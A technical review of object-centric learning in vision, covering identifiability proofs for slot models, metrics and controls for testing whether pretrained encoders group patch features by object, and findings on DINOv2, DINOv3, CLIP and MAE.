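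The standard decoder is not additive because its masks pass through a softmax, which makes each slot's mask depend on all the others. But making it additive helped only slightly, and most of the improvement came from training the encoder on new combinations. A near-perfect score on familiar scenes thus did little to predict the drop on unfamiliar ones. The benefit of this training may also be limited, since *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the extra loss it uses was ineffective for images of more than two objects.

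### Letting objects affect each other

*Interaction Asymmetry* tries to relax the pixel condition. It assumes that objects affect each other, as when a cylinder is reflected in a cube, but in simpler ways than the parts of one object do. It defines the complexity of an interaction using derivatives. At order 0, no pixel depends on both objects. At order 1, a pixel may depend on both, but neither object changes how the pixel responds to the other, so the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ is zero. At order 2, this derivative may be nonzero, but the third derivatives that involve both objects must be zero.

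The theorem requires that interactions between slots be of order n at most, and that any way of dividing a slot reveal an interaction of order n + 1 between its parts. With some technical conditions, these requirements are enough to separate the objects when n is 0, 1 or 2. The case n = 0 gives the 2023 theorem, and n = 1 gives the result for additive decoders. The researchers expect the argument to work for higher orders but have not proved it.

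With n = 2, the image can contain products of variables from different slots, but real shadows still seem to fall outside the proof. If the floor has brightness b and an object's shadow removes a fraction s of the light, the floor's pixel has the value b(1 − s) = b − bs, and the product bs is allowed. However, s depends on where the object stands, rising as the shadow reaches the pixel and falling as it moves away. The theorem allows only low-degree polynomials for interactions between slots, and these cannot describe a pixel that darkens as a shadow passes but has constant brightness before and after.

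The researchers also trained a transformer autoencoder with two penalties. One limited how much information the slots could hold. The other discouraged the decoder from using several slots for one pixel, and it replaced the contrast with products of attention weights, which take less compute. On CLEVR6, they computed an ARI by assigning each pixel to the slot that affected it most. They also computed a Jacobian interaction score, which measures how dominant that slot was and reaches 100 when no other slot affected the pixel.

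| Encoder and decoder | ARI × 100 | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, each slot decoded separately | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot Attention, transformer decoder | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformer for both, no penalties | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer for both, both penalties | 96.5 | 83.8 |

The ARI scores are all above 90, but the interaction scores differ widely. In the second row, the slots divide the pixels almost perfectly by object even though other slots also affect those pixels. A high ARI score is therefore weak evidence that the theorem's pixel condition holds. The model that decoded each slot separately had the highest interaction score but could not reproduce reflections, while the model with both penalties could.

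Limiting capacity seems to have mattered most. The interaction score was 80.3 with only the capacity penalty and 51.6 with only the penalty on sharing pixels. This fits the proof of the 2023 theorem, which depends on slots having no spare capacity. But both scores in the table come from the decoder, so they can't detect information that a slot holds but the decoder doesn't use. The researchers had tried the earlier score, which reads the slots directly, but it gave inconsistent results on CLEVR6.

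Other proofs place assumptions on the slots' distribution. In *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*, Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024) treat the slots across a whole dataset as samples from a mixture model. They prove that the slots are then identifiable up to an equivalence relation, meaning a stated set of harmless changes. They checked the result on simple two-dimensional data and on high-resolution images. Assumptions like this can guarantee separate slots on familiar scenes, but Brady and colleagues (2024) point out that they cannot do so for unseen combinations. That guarantee requires a restriction on how the scene produces the image.

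### How far the proofs reach

Ordinary photographs violate the assumptions of the 2023 theorem. Brady and colleagues (2023) point to reflections and translucent objects, which make one pixel depend on several things, and to the borders where one object hides another. Occlusion can also make invertibility fail, because the colour of a cup completely hidden behind a box cannot be recovered from the image. *Identifiable Object Representations under Spatial Ambiguities* (Kori, Toni and Glocker) addresses this problem by combining slots from several views of the same scene, and gives identifiability guarantees for its method.

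Two identical objects cause a different problem. If two red balls swap slots, the image stays the same, so the generator is not invertible. Brady and colleagues expect their theorem can be adapted to ignore slot order, but leave this for future work.

The theorems also apply only when the losses are exactly zero. Real training always leaves some error, and the theorems give no limit on how much information slots may mix when the losses are small. The experiments suggest that separation improves gradually as the errors shrink, but they cover only a few models on simple images and don't prove that this holds in general.

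Systems such as DINOSAUR, which reconstruct pretrained features instead of pixels, are even further from the theory. Patch features mix information from across the image, so they violate the condition that each output depends on one object, even if every pixel meets it. They may also discard details, and then no decoder can recover the whole scene from them. Brady and colleagues (2024) list an extension to such systems as future work.

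Even where a theorem applies in full, it guarantees little about how a slot encodes its object's properties, because hₖ can be any smooth invertible function. Lachapelle and colleagues give the example of two balls moving in a plane. Their theorem guarantees that each slot describes one ball, but not that one number gives its horizontal position x and another its vertical position y. A slot could store x + y³ and y, or a much more complicated pair. It would still contain both positions, but a simple probe might not find them. *LinSlot* (2026) proves the stronger result that the separate properties can be recovered up to their order, scale and offset, but it assumes that each property adds its own contribution to the slot and that the values of each property follow a mixture of normal distributions.

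## How can one check that an encoder's features cluster by object?

None of these proofs covers an ordinary pretrained encoder, which has no slots, so researchers must measure whether its features separate objects. One method groups the patches of an image by the similarity of their features and compares the groups with labelled objects. Another trains a probe to predict whether two patches belong to the same object. The two methods measure different things, and an encoder can score well on either for reasons that have little to do with objects.

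### Choosing images, layers and features

The test needs images in which people have outlined each object separately, so that two horses have two masks. COCO has such labels, as does ADE20K, a collection of photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes. Some images should show several objects of the same kind, because otherwise an encoder that only recognises categories could pass by separating horses from dogs.

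A vision transformer produces a feature vector for each image patch after every layer. Each layer also computes a query, a key and a value vector for each patch. It compares a patch's query with the keys of all patches to set their weights, then uses those weights to average the values. Researchers can test any of these vectors for clustering by object. They usually start with the last layer's features because other systems normally receive those, but an earlier layer may separate objects better.

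Testing many layers and reporting the best one exaggerates the result. Suppose 24 layers all have a true score of 0.30, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest measured score would then be about 0.36 on average. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) avoids this by choosing layers and other components on 102 images and evaluating them on 101 different ones.

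Some encoders also have a projector, a small extra network used only to compute the training loss. Weng, An and colleagues (2025) found in *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning* that features from before the projector usually clustered better than those after it. They clustered whole images by category, so their result is only a weak guide for patches. One of their measures, the silhouette coefficient, needs no labels. It is high when each vector lies much closer to its own group than to the next nearest group. It cannot replace a comparison with labelled objects, because features that group patches by colour may form equally compact groups.

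The labels must also fit the patch grid. Geusen and Konukoglu (2026), in *Mask-Supervised Object-Centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA*, assign each patch to the mask that fills the largest part of it, and discard background patches. *Objects as Addresses* requires one object to fill at least 60% of a patch. This stricter rule removes ambiguous patches at the borders, but also more of the small objects.

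### Grouping the patches

Geusen and Konukoglu first divide each feature vector by its length. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so it depends only on their directions. They then run k-means, which starts from K random centres, then repeatedly assigns each patch to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its patches until the groups stop changing. Because the result depends on the starting centres, they use five random starts per image.

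The clustering has to run on one image at a time. If it ran on a whole dataset, it might group horses from different photographs together, which would be evidence that the features cluster by category rather than by object.

K-means works best when the features of each object form a compact cloud. But sometimes the features change gradually along the object, so that neighbouring patches are similar but a horse's head and tail are not. A graph cut can handle this better. It links every pair of patches, weights each link by the similarity of their features, and removes links until the patches fall into two groups.

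Suppose an image has two objects of 20 patches each, with a similarity of 0.9 within an object and 0.1 between objects. Separating the objects removes 400 links with a total weight of 40. Cutting off a single patch removes only 19.1, so a rule that minimised this total would isolate one patch. The normalised cut corrects for this:

Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B) / assoc(A) + cut(A, B) / assoc(B)

Here cut(A, B) is the total weight removed, and assoc(A) is the sum, over every patch in A, of the weights of all its links. The value is 0.21 for separating the two objects and 1.03 for isolating one patch, so the method now separates the objects. Further cuts produce more groups. The weights should depend only on the features, because weights that also depend on position would favor grouping patches that are close together.

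### How many groups?

K-means needs the number of groups in advance, and Geusen and Konukoglu set it to the number of labelled objects in each image. This helps the method considerably. Suppose that each patch has a single feature, and that an image shows two horses and a dog:

| Animal | Features of its three patches |
|---|---|
| First horse | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 |
| Second horse | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 |
| Dog | 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 |

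With K = 3, k-means separates all three animals and gets a perfect ARI of 1. With K = 2, it merges the horses and scores 0.5, and with K = 4, it splits one animal and scores 0.84. The features place the horses close together, and we know that there are two only from the labels.

Using the true number is reasonable for comparing encoders, since they all get the same help, but it does not show that someone without labels could recover the objects. To support that claim, researchers can report the score for a range of values of K, or use a method that estimates the number of clusters from the data. *Objects as Addresses* uses mean-shift, which repeatedly moves each vector to the average of all vectors within a fixed radius and groups those that end up in the same place.

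The radius then largely determines the number of groups, which K set directly. In the example, a radius of 0.2 gives three groups and a radius of 1 gives two. *Objects as Addresses* therefore chooses a radius for each kind of feature on separate labelled images and keeps it fixed for the test. Discarding the background beforehand also relies on help from the labels, because in ordinary use nobody has marked which patches belong to objects.

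### Scoring the groups

The numbers that a clustering method gives its groups are arbitrary, so the score has to compare pairs of patches. The Rand index, RI, is the share of pairs on which the two groupings agree, either by putting both patches together or by keeping them apart. But random groups also agree on many pairs, and how many depends on the number and sizes of the groups. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

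ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (1 − expected RI)

The expected value is the average for random groupings with the same group sizes. For calculation, let C(m) = m(m − 1)/2, the number of pairs among m patches. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of patches that belong to object i and also to predicted group j. Object i has aᵢ patches in total, group j has bⱼ, and the image has n. Then

ARI = (S − AB/T) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/T)

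with S = Σᵢⱼ C(nᵢⱼ), A = Σᵢ C(aᵢ), B = Σⱼ C(bⱼ) and T = C(n).

Suppose eight patches belong to two objects of four, and a clustering method puts one patch of the first object in the wrong group:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Object 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Then S = 3 + 0 + 0 + 6 = 9, A = 6 + 6 = 12, B = 3 + 10 = 13 and T = 28. The term AB/T is about 5.57, so ARI = (9 − 5.57)/(12.5 − 5.57) ≈ 0.49. The plain Rand index is 0.75, because the groupings agree on 21 of the 28 pairs, but random groupings of these sizes would average about 0.51. The single misplaced patch roughly halves the ARI because all seven pairs that include it are wrong.

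The score is useless for an image with one object, because it is 0 if the object is split in any way and 0/0 if the object is left whole. Geusen and Konukoglu therefore average only over images with at least two labelled objects.

FG-ARI ignores the background, so it can miss large errors. Suppose a method groups the eight object patches perfectly, but each of the two groups also includes four of the image's eight background patches. Half of each predicted mask is wrong, yet FG-ARI is 1. If the background counts as a third group, the ARI drops to 0.18. *The Background Also Matters* (2023) calls this version all-ARI and recommends it for that reason.

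### Measuring how well the masks fit

Overlap scores are more sensitive to a mask that spills into the background. For a predicted mask P and a labelled mask G, the ratio of shared to combined area is called the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(P, G) = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

In the example with the spill, each mask shares four patches with its object, and together the mask and object cover eight, so the IoU is 4/8 = 0.5.

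Mean best overlap (mBO) averages the highest IoU for each of the M labelled objects:

mBO = (1/M) Σₖ maxⱼ IoU(Pⱼ, Gₖ)

With mBO, two objects can share the same best mask. Mean intersection over union (mIoU), as *SPOT* (2023) computes it, pairs masks with objects one to one, using the pairing with the highest total IoU. If one mask covers two objects of four patches each, the mBO is 0.5, but the mIoU is 0.25 because the second object has no mask left and scores zero.

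Papers that report mIoU may compute it differently. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) distinguishes a version for individual objects from a version for categories, in which two horses count as one region. The survey *Unsupervised Object Discovery* (2024) warns that methods differ in the details of the calculation and that including the background can change the score considerably.

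These scores also penalise splitting and merging differently. The next table shows two errors for an image with one object of 20 patches and two objects of two patches each, excluding the background.

| Error | ARI | mBO | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large object split into halves | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Two small objects merged | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The merger barely lowers the ARI, because 190 of the 192 pairs that belong together come from the large object. *xMOD* (2025) describes this bias towards large objects and adds a score called F1@50, which counts whole objects instead of pixels. An object counts as found if a mask overlaps it by at least half, and the score combines the share of objects found with the share of masks that match an object.

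In the table, splitting the large object lowered the ARI by almost two thirds. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (Dittadi, Papa and colleagues, 2022) says that the ARI, unlike overlap scores, does not penalise splitting, and *SPOT* goes further, saying that FG-ARI promotes it. The table shows that neither claim holds as a general rule. Whether splitting or merging lowers the score more depends on the sizes of the objects. When Dittadi and colleagues evaluated four object-centric models on five datasets, the ranking of the models also changed substantially from one score to another. It is therefore safer to report an ARI together with an overlap score that includes the background.

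### The same-object probe

Li and colleagues compared three forms of the same-object probe. Each computes a score t from the features x and y of two patches and turns it into a probability with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The table gives the number of learned values in each form when x and y each contain 1,024 numbers.

| Form | Score t | Learned values |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ + b | 1,025 |
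| Diagonal quadratic | Σᵢ wᵢxᵢyᵢ + b | 1,025 |
| Full quadratic | Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ + b | 524,801 |

In the full form, W is symmetric, so the order of the two patches makes no difference.

A linear probe cannot compare two patches, because it adds up a separate contribution from each. Suppose one feature is 1 on object A and −1 on object B. The features of a pair add up to 2 if both patches are on A, −2 if both are on B, and 0 if they are on different objects. The different-object pairs lie in the middle, so no single threshold separates them from the same-object pairs. A threshold on the product of the two features does, because the product is 1 for every same-object pair and −1 for every different-object pair.

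The diagonal form multiplies each feature only by the same feature in the other patch, so it fails when several features carry the object's identity jointly. Suppose the patches of A have the features (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and those of B have (−2, 1) and (1, −2). The two features add up to 1 in each patch of A and −1 in each patch of B. A full quadratic probe with every entry of W set to 1 multiplies the two patches' sums, so it gives every same-object pair a score of 1 and every different-object pair a score of −1. A diagonal probe with both weights set to 1 gives the two patches of A a score of −4 but gives the first patch of A and the second patch of B a score of 4, when the same-object pair should score higher. Setting both weights to −1 swaps those two scores, but the first patches of A and B then score 5, above the 4 for the two patches of A, and no other weights separate all the pairs.

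The full form has half a million learned values, which make it easier for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training images. Geusen and Konukoglu use a restricted version that reduces each patch to 32 numbers and then applies a diagonal comparison to them. For features of 1,024 numbers, this version needs 32,801 learned values.

Researchers train and test these probes on pairs of patches from the same image. They can evaluate a probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen same-object pair higher than a randomly chosen different-object pair. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

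### What training with labels changes

K-means gives every feature equal weight, so the groups follow whatever differences are largest. A probe can learn to ignore large differences that have nothing to do with object identity. Suppose two people both wear red shirts and white trousers, and that each patch has two features:

| Patches | Colour feature | Identity feature |
|---|---|---|
| First person's shirt | 10 | 1 |
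| First person's trousers | −10 | 1 |
| Second person's shirt | 10 | −1 |
| Second person's trousers | −10 | −1 |

With K = 2, k-means puts the shirts in one group and the trousers in the other, because the colours are 20 apart and the identities only 2. If each person has two shirt patches and two trouser patches, the ARI is −0.17, slightly worse than chance. A diagonal probe that gives colour a weight of zero separates the two people perfectly.

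Clustering tests whether the distances between features depend mainly on which object the features belong to. A probe tests the weaker claim that object identity can be read out from the features at all, and it can establish this even when the objects are not apparent from looking at the features.

Good clustering does not quite guarantee a good probe, though, because k-means adapts to each image, while a probe must apply the same weights and threshold to all of them. If two patches at a distance of 1 belong to the same object in some images and to different objects in others, k-means may still cluster every image correctly even though a simple probe fails.

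### Ruling out other explanations

Nearness is the most obvious alternative explanation for a good score, since two patches on the same object are usually close together. In *Objects as Addresses*, nearness alone distinguished pairs of patches on one object in COCO from pairs on two objects of the same category with an AUC of 0.79. To control for this, the researchers sample equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs at every offset, such as three patches across and one down, so that distance and direction no longer help. Matching pairs this way also leaves out most of the easy pairs in the middle of objects, because adjacent patches on different objects occur only where objects touch.

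*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a similar design in an experiment with people. Participants judged whether two dots lay on the same object. The researchers matched the distance between the dots across same-object and different-object pairs, at both a near and a far setting. Using two distances also shows whether performance declines as the dots get farther apart.

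The equivalent check for clustering is to group the patches by their coordinates alone. If two objects are far apart, this gives a perfect score without using any features. *Objects as Addresses* reports an FG-ARI of 0.325 for this method on COCO images with repeated objects, so zero is too low a baseline for such images. Researchers can also replace the image's features with those of another image, keeping the same grid. This preserves the usual layout of photographs but breaks the connection between the features and the objects in the original image.

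Colour and texture can also produce good groups, for example when a brown horse stands beside a white one. Clustering patches by their average colour shows how much of the grouping they explain. For probes, the usual baseline is cosine similarity, x · y/(‖x‖‖y‖), with only a threshold fitted to the labels. This measures how well general resemblance between the features predicts whether two patches belong to the same object, without learned weights. It doesn't isolate colour, because the features also encode category and position.

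A more direct control is to make the objects look the same. *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) trains probes on images with two identical blobs, so the probes cannot use colour, texture or shape to tell the blobs apart. It then rotates each patch in place, which preserves the patch's content and position but breaks the outline that runs from patch to patch. If a probe does worse on the rotated patches, it was relying partly on continuous outlines. The blobs still differ in position, so distances still need to be matched.

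Class is a separate problem, because an encoder that only labels each patch "horse" or "dog" will still separate a horse from a dog. Geusen and Konukoglu score their probe only on pairs from the same class, so the probe must distinguish one horse from another. Li and colleagues also built a comparison probe that predicts the class of each patch and then checks whether the predictions agree. If a same-object probe does no better than this comparison probe, class alone may explain its score. For clustering, the corresponding control is to use images with several objects of the same class.

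Object size affects the average because large objects have far more pairs of patches. An object of 100 patches has 4,950 pairs and an object of 10 has 45, so one large object can outweigh a hundred small ones. Averaging by image limits this imbalance, and separate results for small and large objects show whether it affects the result.

Object size is also tied to the distance between paired points, so a probe can score differently on small and large objects even when size itself has no effect. Suppose a probe is right on 90% of near pairs and 60% of far pairs, whatever the object's size. If 90% of the pairs on small objects are near but only 30% of those on large objects are, the probe will score 87% on small objects and 69% on large ones. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) handles this with stratified matching, which compares pairs only within the same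 band of distance and then averages over the bands. In this example, stratified matching removes the difference.

A probe can seem accurate just by always giving the more common answer. In an image with three objects of ten patches each, 300 of the 435 pairs lie on different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 69% of the time. In the data used by Li and colleagues, this figure was 72.6%. Using equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs lowers it to 50%, and any constant answer has an AUC of 0.5.

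A good score might also come from the encoder's design or from the probe. To test the design, researchers can score an untrained network with the same architecture, because its features still carry information about position and pixels. To test the probe, they can train it on shuffled labels. Its score on the training images then shows how much it can memorise. If it scores above chance on new images, there is an error somewhere, such as the same photographs appearing in both training and test sets. Shuffling adds nothing to a clustering test, because the ARI already corrects for random groups.

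Using several kinds of probe gives further protection. Singal trains a full quadratic probe, a probe on the products of matching features (the diagonal form above, although Singal calls it linear) and a small neural network. If only the neural network finds the objects, it may have computed them from other cues. If all three find them, the features probably encode the objects in a fairly simple form.

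### What each result supports

The table applies only if the researchers chose the layer using separate images and ran the relevant controls. None of these results shows that the network uses the grouping. Showing that requires an intervention.

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| K-means with the true number of groups beats coordinates, colour and an untrained network | Objects account for much of the geometry of the features, given their number | Whether the groups would appear without that number, and whether they separate objects of the same kind |
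| Clustering also succeeds on objects of the same kind, without the true number | The features group patches by individual object | Whether the groups have accurate outlines, which requires an overlap score that includes the background |
| A probe beats the majority answer on unmatched pairs | The features help to predict which patches belong together | Whether the probe relies on nearness, appearance or category |
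| A probe beats its controls on matched pairs from one category | The features distinguish individual objects beyond what nearness and category explain | Whether objects dominate the geometry, and which other cues the probe uses |
| The probe succeeds but clustering fails | Object identity is present, but other differences between patches are larger or the groups have an unsuitable shape | Whether another clustering method would find the objects |
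| Both fail | These methods did not find object identity in the chosen features | Whether another layer or another form of probe would reveal it |

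## Do pretrained vision encoders group features by object?

The best-known evidence that pretrained vision encoders group features by object comes from Li and colleagues' same-object probe, which predicts whether two image patches belong to the same object. They divided photographs from ADE20K into 1,369 patches each, computed the features with frozen encoders, and trained quadratic probes on pairs drawn from 64 random patches per image. With DINOv2-Large, the probe classified 90.2% of pairs correctly.

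The study compared encoders trained in four ways. DINOv2 learns by matching the outputs of two copies of a network on different crops of the same photograph. CLIP learns to match photographs with captions. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in the missing pixels of an image with many patches hidden. The fourth encoder learns from human labels to classify ImageNet photographs.

Always answering "different" would score 72.6%, which leaves 27.4 points to gain. DINOv2-Large gained 17.6 of them, or 64%.

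| Encoder | Best accuracy | Share of the 27.4 points gained | Depth of best layer (last layer = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 51% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 54% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 14% | 0.13 |

The MAE result is even weaker than it looks, because a rule with only one learned number scored 77.2%. The rule answers "same" whenever the distance between two patches is below that number. The paper describes this as distance between embeddings, but distance in the image would better explain why it gives one score for the whole dataset rather than one per encoder.

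A probe can also do well on these pairs without separating individual objects. When *Objects as Addresses* reconstructed the sampling, only 1.0% of the pairs fell on two objects of the same category, so a probe could get all of those wrong and still be 99% accurate. On the same kind of pairs from PASCAL VOC photographs, checking only whether two patches shared a category gave an AUC of 0.948.

Li and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards, their quadratic probe beat the comparison probe that uses only class, which suggests that the features contain more than class. However, the class probe misclassifies some patches, so part of its deficit may come from these errors rather than from a lack of information about individual objects.

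### Identical red cars

To test individual objects directly, the researchers made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe linked patches that looked alike, such as parts of a car and the boat's hull. In the middle layers, it linked patches of the same car. Towards the end of the network, it increasingly grouped all the red cars as one object.

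They measured the change on a simpler image with two identical cars and a boat. Before layer 12 of 24, pairs of patches from different cars mostly scored near 0, as they should. Their scores then rose, many to nearly 1 by the last layer. Scores for pairs from the same car rose from about 0.5 in the early layers towards 1. The probe therefore got better at grouping the patches of one car, but it also began to group patches from different cars together.

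Li and colleagues suggest that the late layers discard position, which is all that can distinguish identical patches. A vision transformer adds a position code to each patch, and two patches with the same pixels and the same code would have the same queries, keys and values, and therefore the same output. The researchers trained linear probes to recover each patch's coordinates, and the error rose markedly at layer 21. But the cars began to merge well before that, so the loss of position probably explains only part of the merging.

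In another test, the researchers took four identical cars and subtracted the features of each patch on the first car from those of the matching patch on each of the others. The differences formed three clusters, one for each of the other cars, which they interpret as a compact code for object identity. However, each car's patches are all the same distance and direction from their matches on the first car, so the position codes alone could produce these clusters.

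These tests used only a few constructed images, and the merging may be less complete in ordinary photographs. At layer 18, where the probe was most accurate overall, it could still tell overlapping deer apart and group separate visible parts of the same deer.

### How the signal changes with distance

Random pairs of patches from one object usually lie close together, so a probe can have a high average score even if it fails to connect the two ends of a bus. Singal trained similar probes on DINOv2-Large and its successor DINOv3-Large, using equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. The table gives the average probability of "same object" that the probe assigned to pairs from one object, at an early layer of DINOv3.

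| Object size | 0–3 patches apart | 3–6 | 6–10 | 10–15 | 15–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 patches | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 64 patches or more | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Singal fitted an exponential curve that levels off at a floor:

P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

Here d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the score falls, a is the size of the part that depends on distance, and c is the floor. On COCO, the fit for DINOv3 gave λ ≈ 5.5 and c ≈ 0.43, so the part that depends on distance halves about every 3.8 patches, and about 7% of it remains at 15 patches. CLIP gave a similar curve, with λ ≈ 7.6 and c ≈ 0.42.

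The exact numbers depend on the probe. In DINOv3, the drop from near pairs to far pairs was 0.19 with a full quadratic probe and 0.44 with a small neural network. The decay appeared with all three kinds of probe, so Singal attributes the decay itself to the encoder but gives little weight to any particular value of λ.

This decay affects large objects most. The probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of two to four patches but only 61.6% on objects of 64 or more. At any one distance, it does almost equally well on small and large objects, so it seems to do worse on large objects overall mainly because they contain more distant pairs.

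Singal calls the decay "close to expected", because features vary smoothly across an image and neighbouring patches resemble each other. The more surprising claim is that the score levels off instead of falling to chance. But unless equally distant patches of different objects score lower, a floor of 0.43 doesn't show that distant patches of one object remain linked. The floor also varies greatly with depth. In DINOv2 it fell from 0.53 about a quarter of the way through the network to nearly zero at the end, although these fits cover only four layers and some are unreliable.

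### Objects of the same class, and their parts

Singal links the floor to object class. At each model's strongest layer, the probe was less likely to separate two objects correctly if they belonged to the same class, by 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. The gap remained 12.6 points when the pairs were equally far apart and 13.1 points when the objects were of similar size. With plain cosine similarity and a tuned threshold, the gap was 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3.

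The trained probe therefore seems to depend on class more than plain similarity does. Singal attributes this to the encoder, but the probe's training may also contribute. In ordinary photographs, most pairs of different objects also differ in class, so a probe trained on them can do well by giving class a large weight. A probe trained only on pairs from the same class might be better at distinguishing objects of the same class using the same features.

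The effect of depth is also unclear. In DINOv2, the deficit was 6.7 points a quarter of the way through the network, 13.5 at the middle and 4.0 at the last layer, whereas the red-car test suggests the deficit should be largest at the end. The two results may be compatible, because the deficit is a difference between two success rates. It can shrink when the probe gets worse at separating objects of different classes, even if it gets no better at separating objects of the same class.

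The probe also grouped parts with wholes. It linked a patch on a mug's handle to a patch elsewhere on the mug as often as it linked pairs of mug patches in general. This probably reflects the labels as much as the encoder, since the probe learned from ADE20K's outlines, which normally include the handle as part of the mug. When Singal compared objects of similar size, partly hidden objects were as easy to group as fully visible ones. Without that control, the partly hidden objects scored 8 to 10 points higher.

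### Information inside the attention heads

Each layer of a vision transformer has several attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. *Objects as Addresses* used its matched pairs from objects of the same category to test whether individual heads separate objects better than the patch features do.

Across eight encoders, the similarity of patch features was only slightly better than chance at grouping patches by object on COCO, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.61. The attention weights between patches did better in every encoder, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.77. Within the same attention heads, the queries and keys were best at distinguishing individual objects, while the values were best at distinguishing categories.

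The researchers then reduced each patch to five numbers that describe where it tends to attend. They averaged the keys at each position in the grid over 102 images and fitted the averages with a quadratic function of row r and column c:

k(r, c) ≈ b₀ + r·b₁ + c·b₂ + r²·b₃ + c²·b₄ + rc·b₅

Each b is a vector. The first doesn't affect where a query attends, because it adds the same amount to the query's score at every position. The dot products of a patch's query with the other five vectors show which region the patch would attend to if the keys contained only position. The paper calls these five numbers the patch's spatial request.

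To test whether these numbers separate objects, the researchers used mean-shift to group them and, separately, the encoders' final features on 1,587 COCO images that each contain at least two objects of one category. In the table, the AUC columns use the matched pairs, and the FG-ARI columns score the groups.

| Encoder | AUC, patch features | AUC, attention | FG-ARI, final features | FG-ARI, spatial requests |
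|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.586 | 0.608 | 0.194 | 0.398 |
| DINOv2 | 0.565 | 0.738 | 0.289 | 0.615 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.565 | 0.730 | 0.265 | 0.585 |
| DINOv3 | 0.602 | 0.765 | 0.380 | 0.585 |
| MAE | 0.610 | 0.765 | 0.177 | 0.617 |
| CLIP | 0.611 | 0.746 | 0.209 | 0.511 |
| SigLIP | 0.562 | 0.702 | 0.154 | 0.445 |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.252 | 0.233 |

Registers are extra vectors that don't belong to any patch. SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from images and captions. DINOv3 was the only encoder whose final features scored above 0.325, the score for patch coordinates alone on these images.

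The spatial requests did much better in most encoders, even though they contain only five numbers per patch. Queries are linear functions of a layer's input features, so those features must already contain the information that separates the objects. This information seems to occupy only a few directions among hundreds, so a trained probe might recover more of it than cosine similarity did.

Choosing the head and the radius required labelled images, so the method does not find objects fully automatically. It also breaks the background into many pieces. In the encoder trained on ImageNet labels, no head stood out from the others.

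Other object information is spread more widely through the network. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues, 2026) describes Object-DINO, a method for finding the relevant heads without labels. For each head, it measures the similarity between patches separately for queries, keys and values, then averages the three results into one map. It then divides all the heads into five groups with similar maps and keeps the group with the most heads from the final layer.

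Four of the twelve final-layer heads were seldom selected, while many heads from earlier layers were. The researchers fed the selected heads into TokenCut, a graph-cut method that finds one object per image. They counted an image as correct if the predicted box and a labelled box had an IoU above 0.5. On PASCAL VOC 2007, using the selected heads raised the share of correct images from 26.0% to 30.8% with DINOv3 and from 16.2% to 25.7% with DINOv2. With DINOv3, using only the selected heads from the final layer gave 27.5%, so most of the improvement came from the earlier layers.

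However, Rawlekar and colleagues acknowledge that their method separates only foreground from background, so it may not distinguish two horses standing together. The heads it selects may therefore differ from those that separate individual objects. *Objects as Addresses* found relatively few of the latter in most encoders.

### Differences between training methods

Li and colleagues suggest why some encoders did better on their test. DINO is trained to produce features that stay the same across crops of an image, which often show the same object, and CLIP is trained on captions, which often name objects. These explanations are plausible but hard to test by comparing existing encoders, because the encoders also differ in their training images. DINOv2, for example, was trained on 142 million images, about a hundred times as many as a standard ImageNet encoder.

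MAE is instead trained to fill in missing pixels, so it has to predict which texture and colour belong in each hidden patch. In *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that MAE's patches form much clearer groups than those of two other encoders. They measured the variance of the cosine similarities between all pairs of patches in an image, which is high when some pairs are very alike and others very different. The variance was 0.075 for MAE, 0.012 for an encoder trained on labels and 0.003 for MoCo, which learns by matching altered versions of an image.

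The grouping appeared early in MAE's training and became stronger. The variance does not show what the groups correspond to, but Shin and colleagues conclude from example images that they follow texture and colour. Such groups will match an object only if it looks uniform and stands out from its surroundings.

Singal's same-object probe reached an AUC of only 0.54 for MAE on COCO, but this low score probably reflects the chosen layer or the probe more than what MAE represents. Nearness alone gave 0.79 on COCO pairs from one category, and MAE's input includes a position code for every patch. In the table above, MAE's attention separates objects of one category as well as DINOv3's does.

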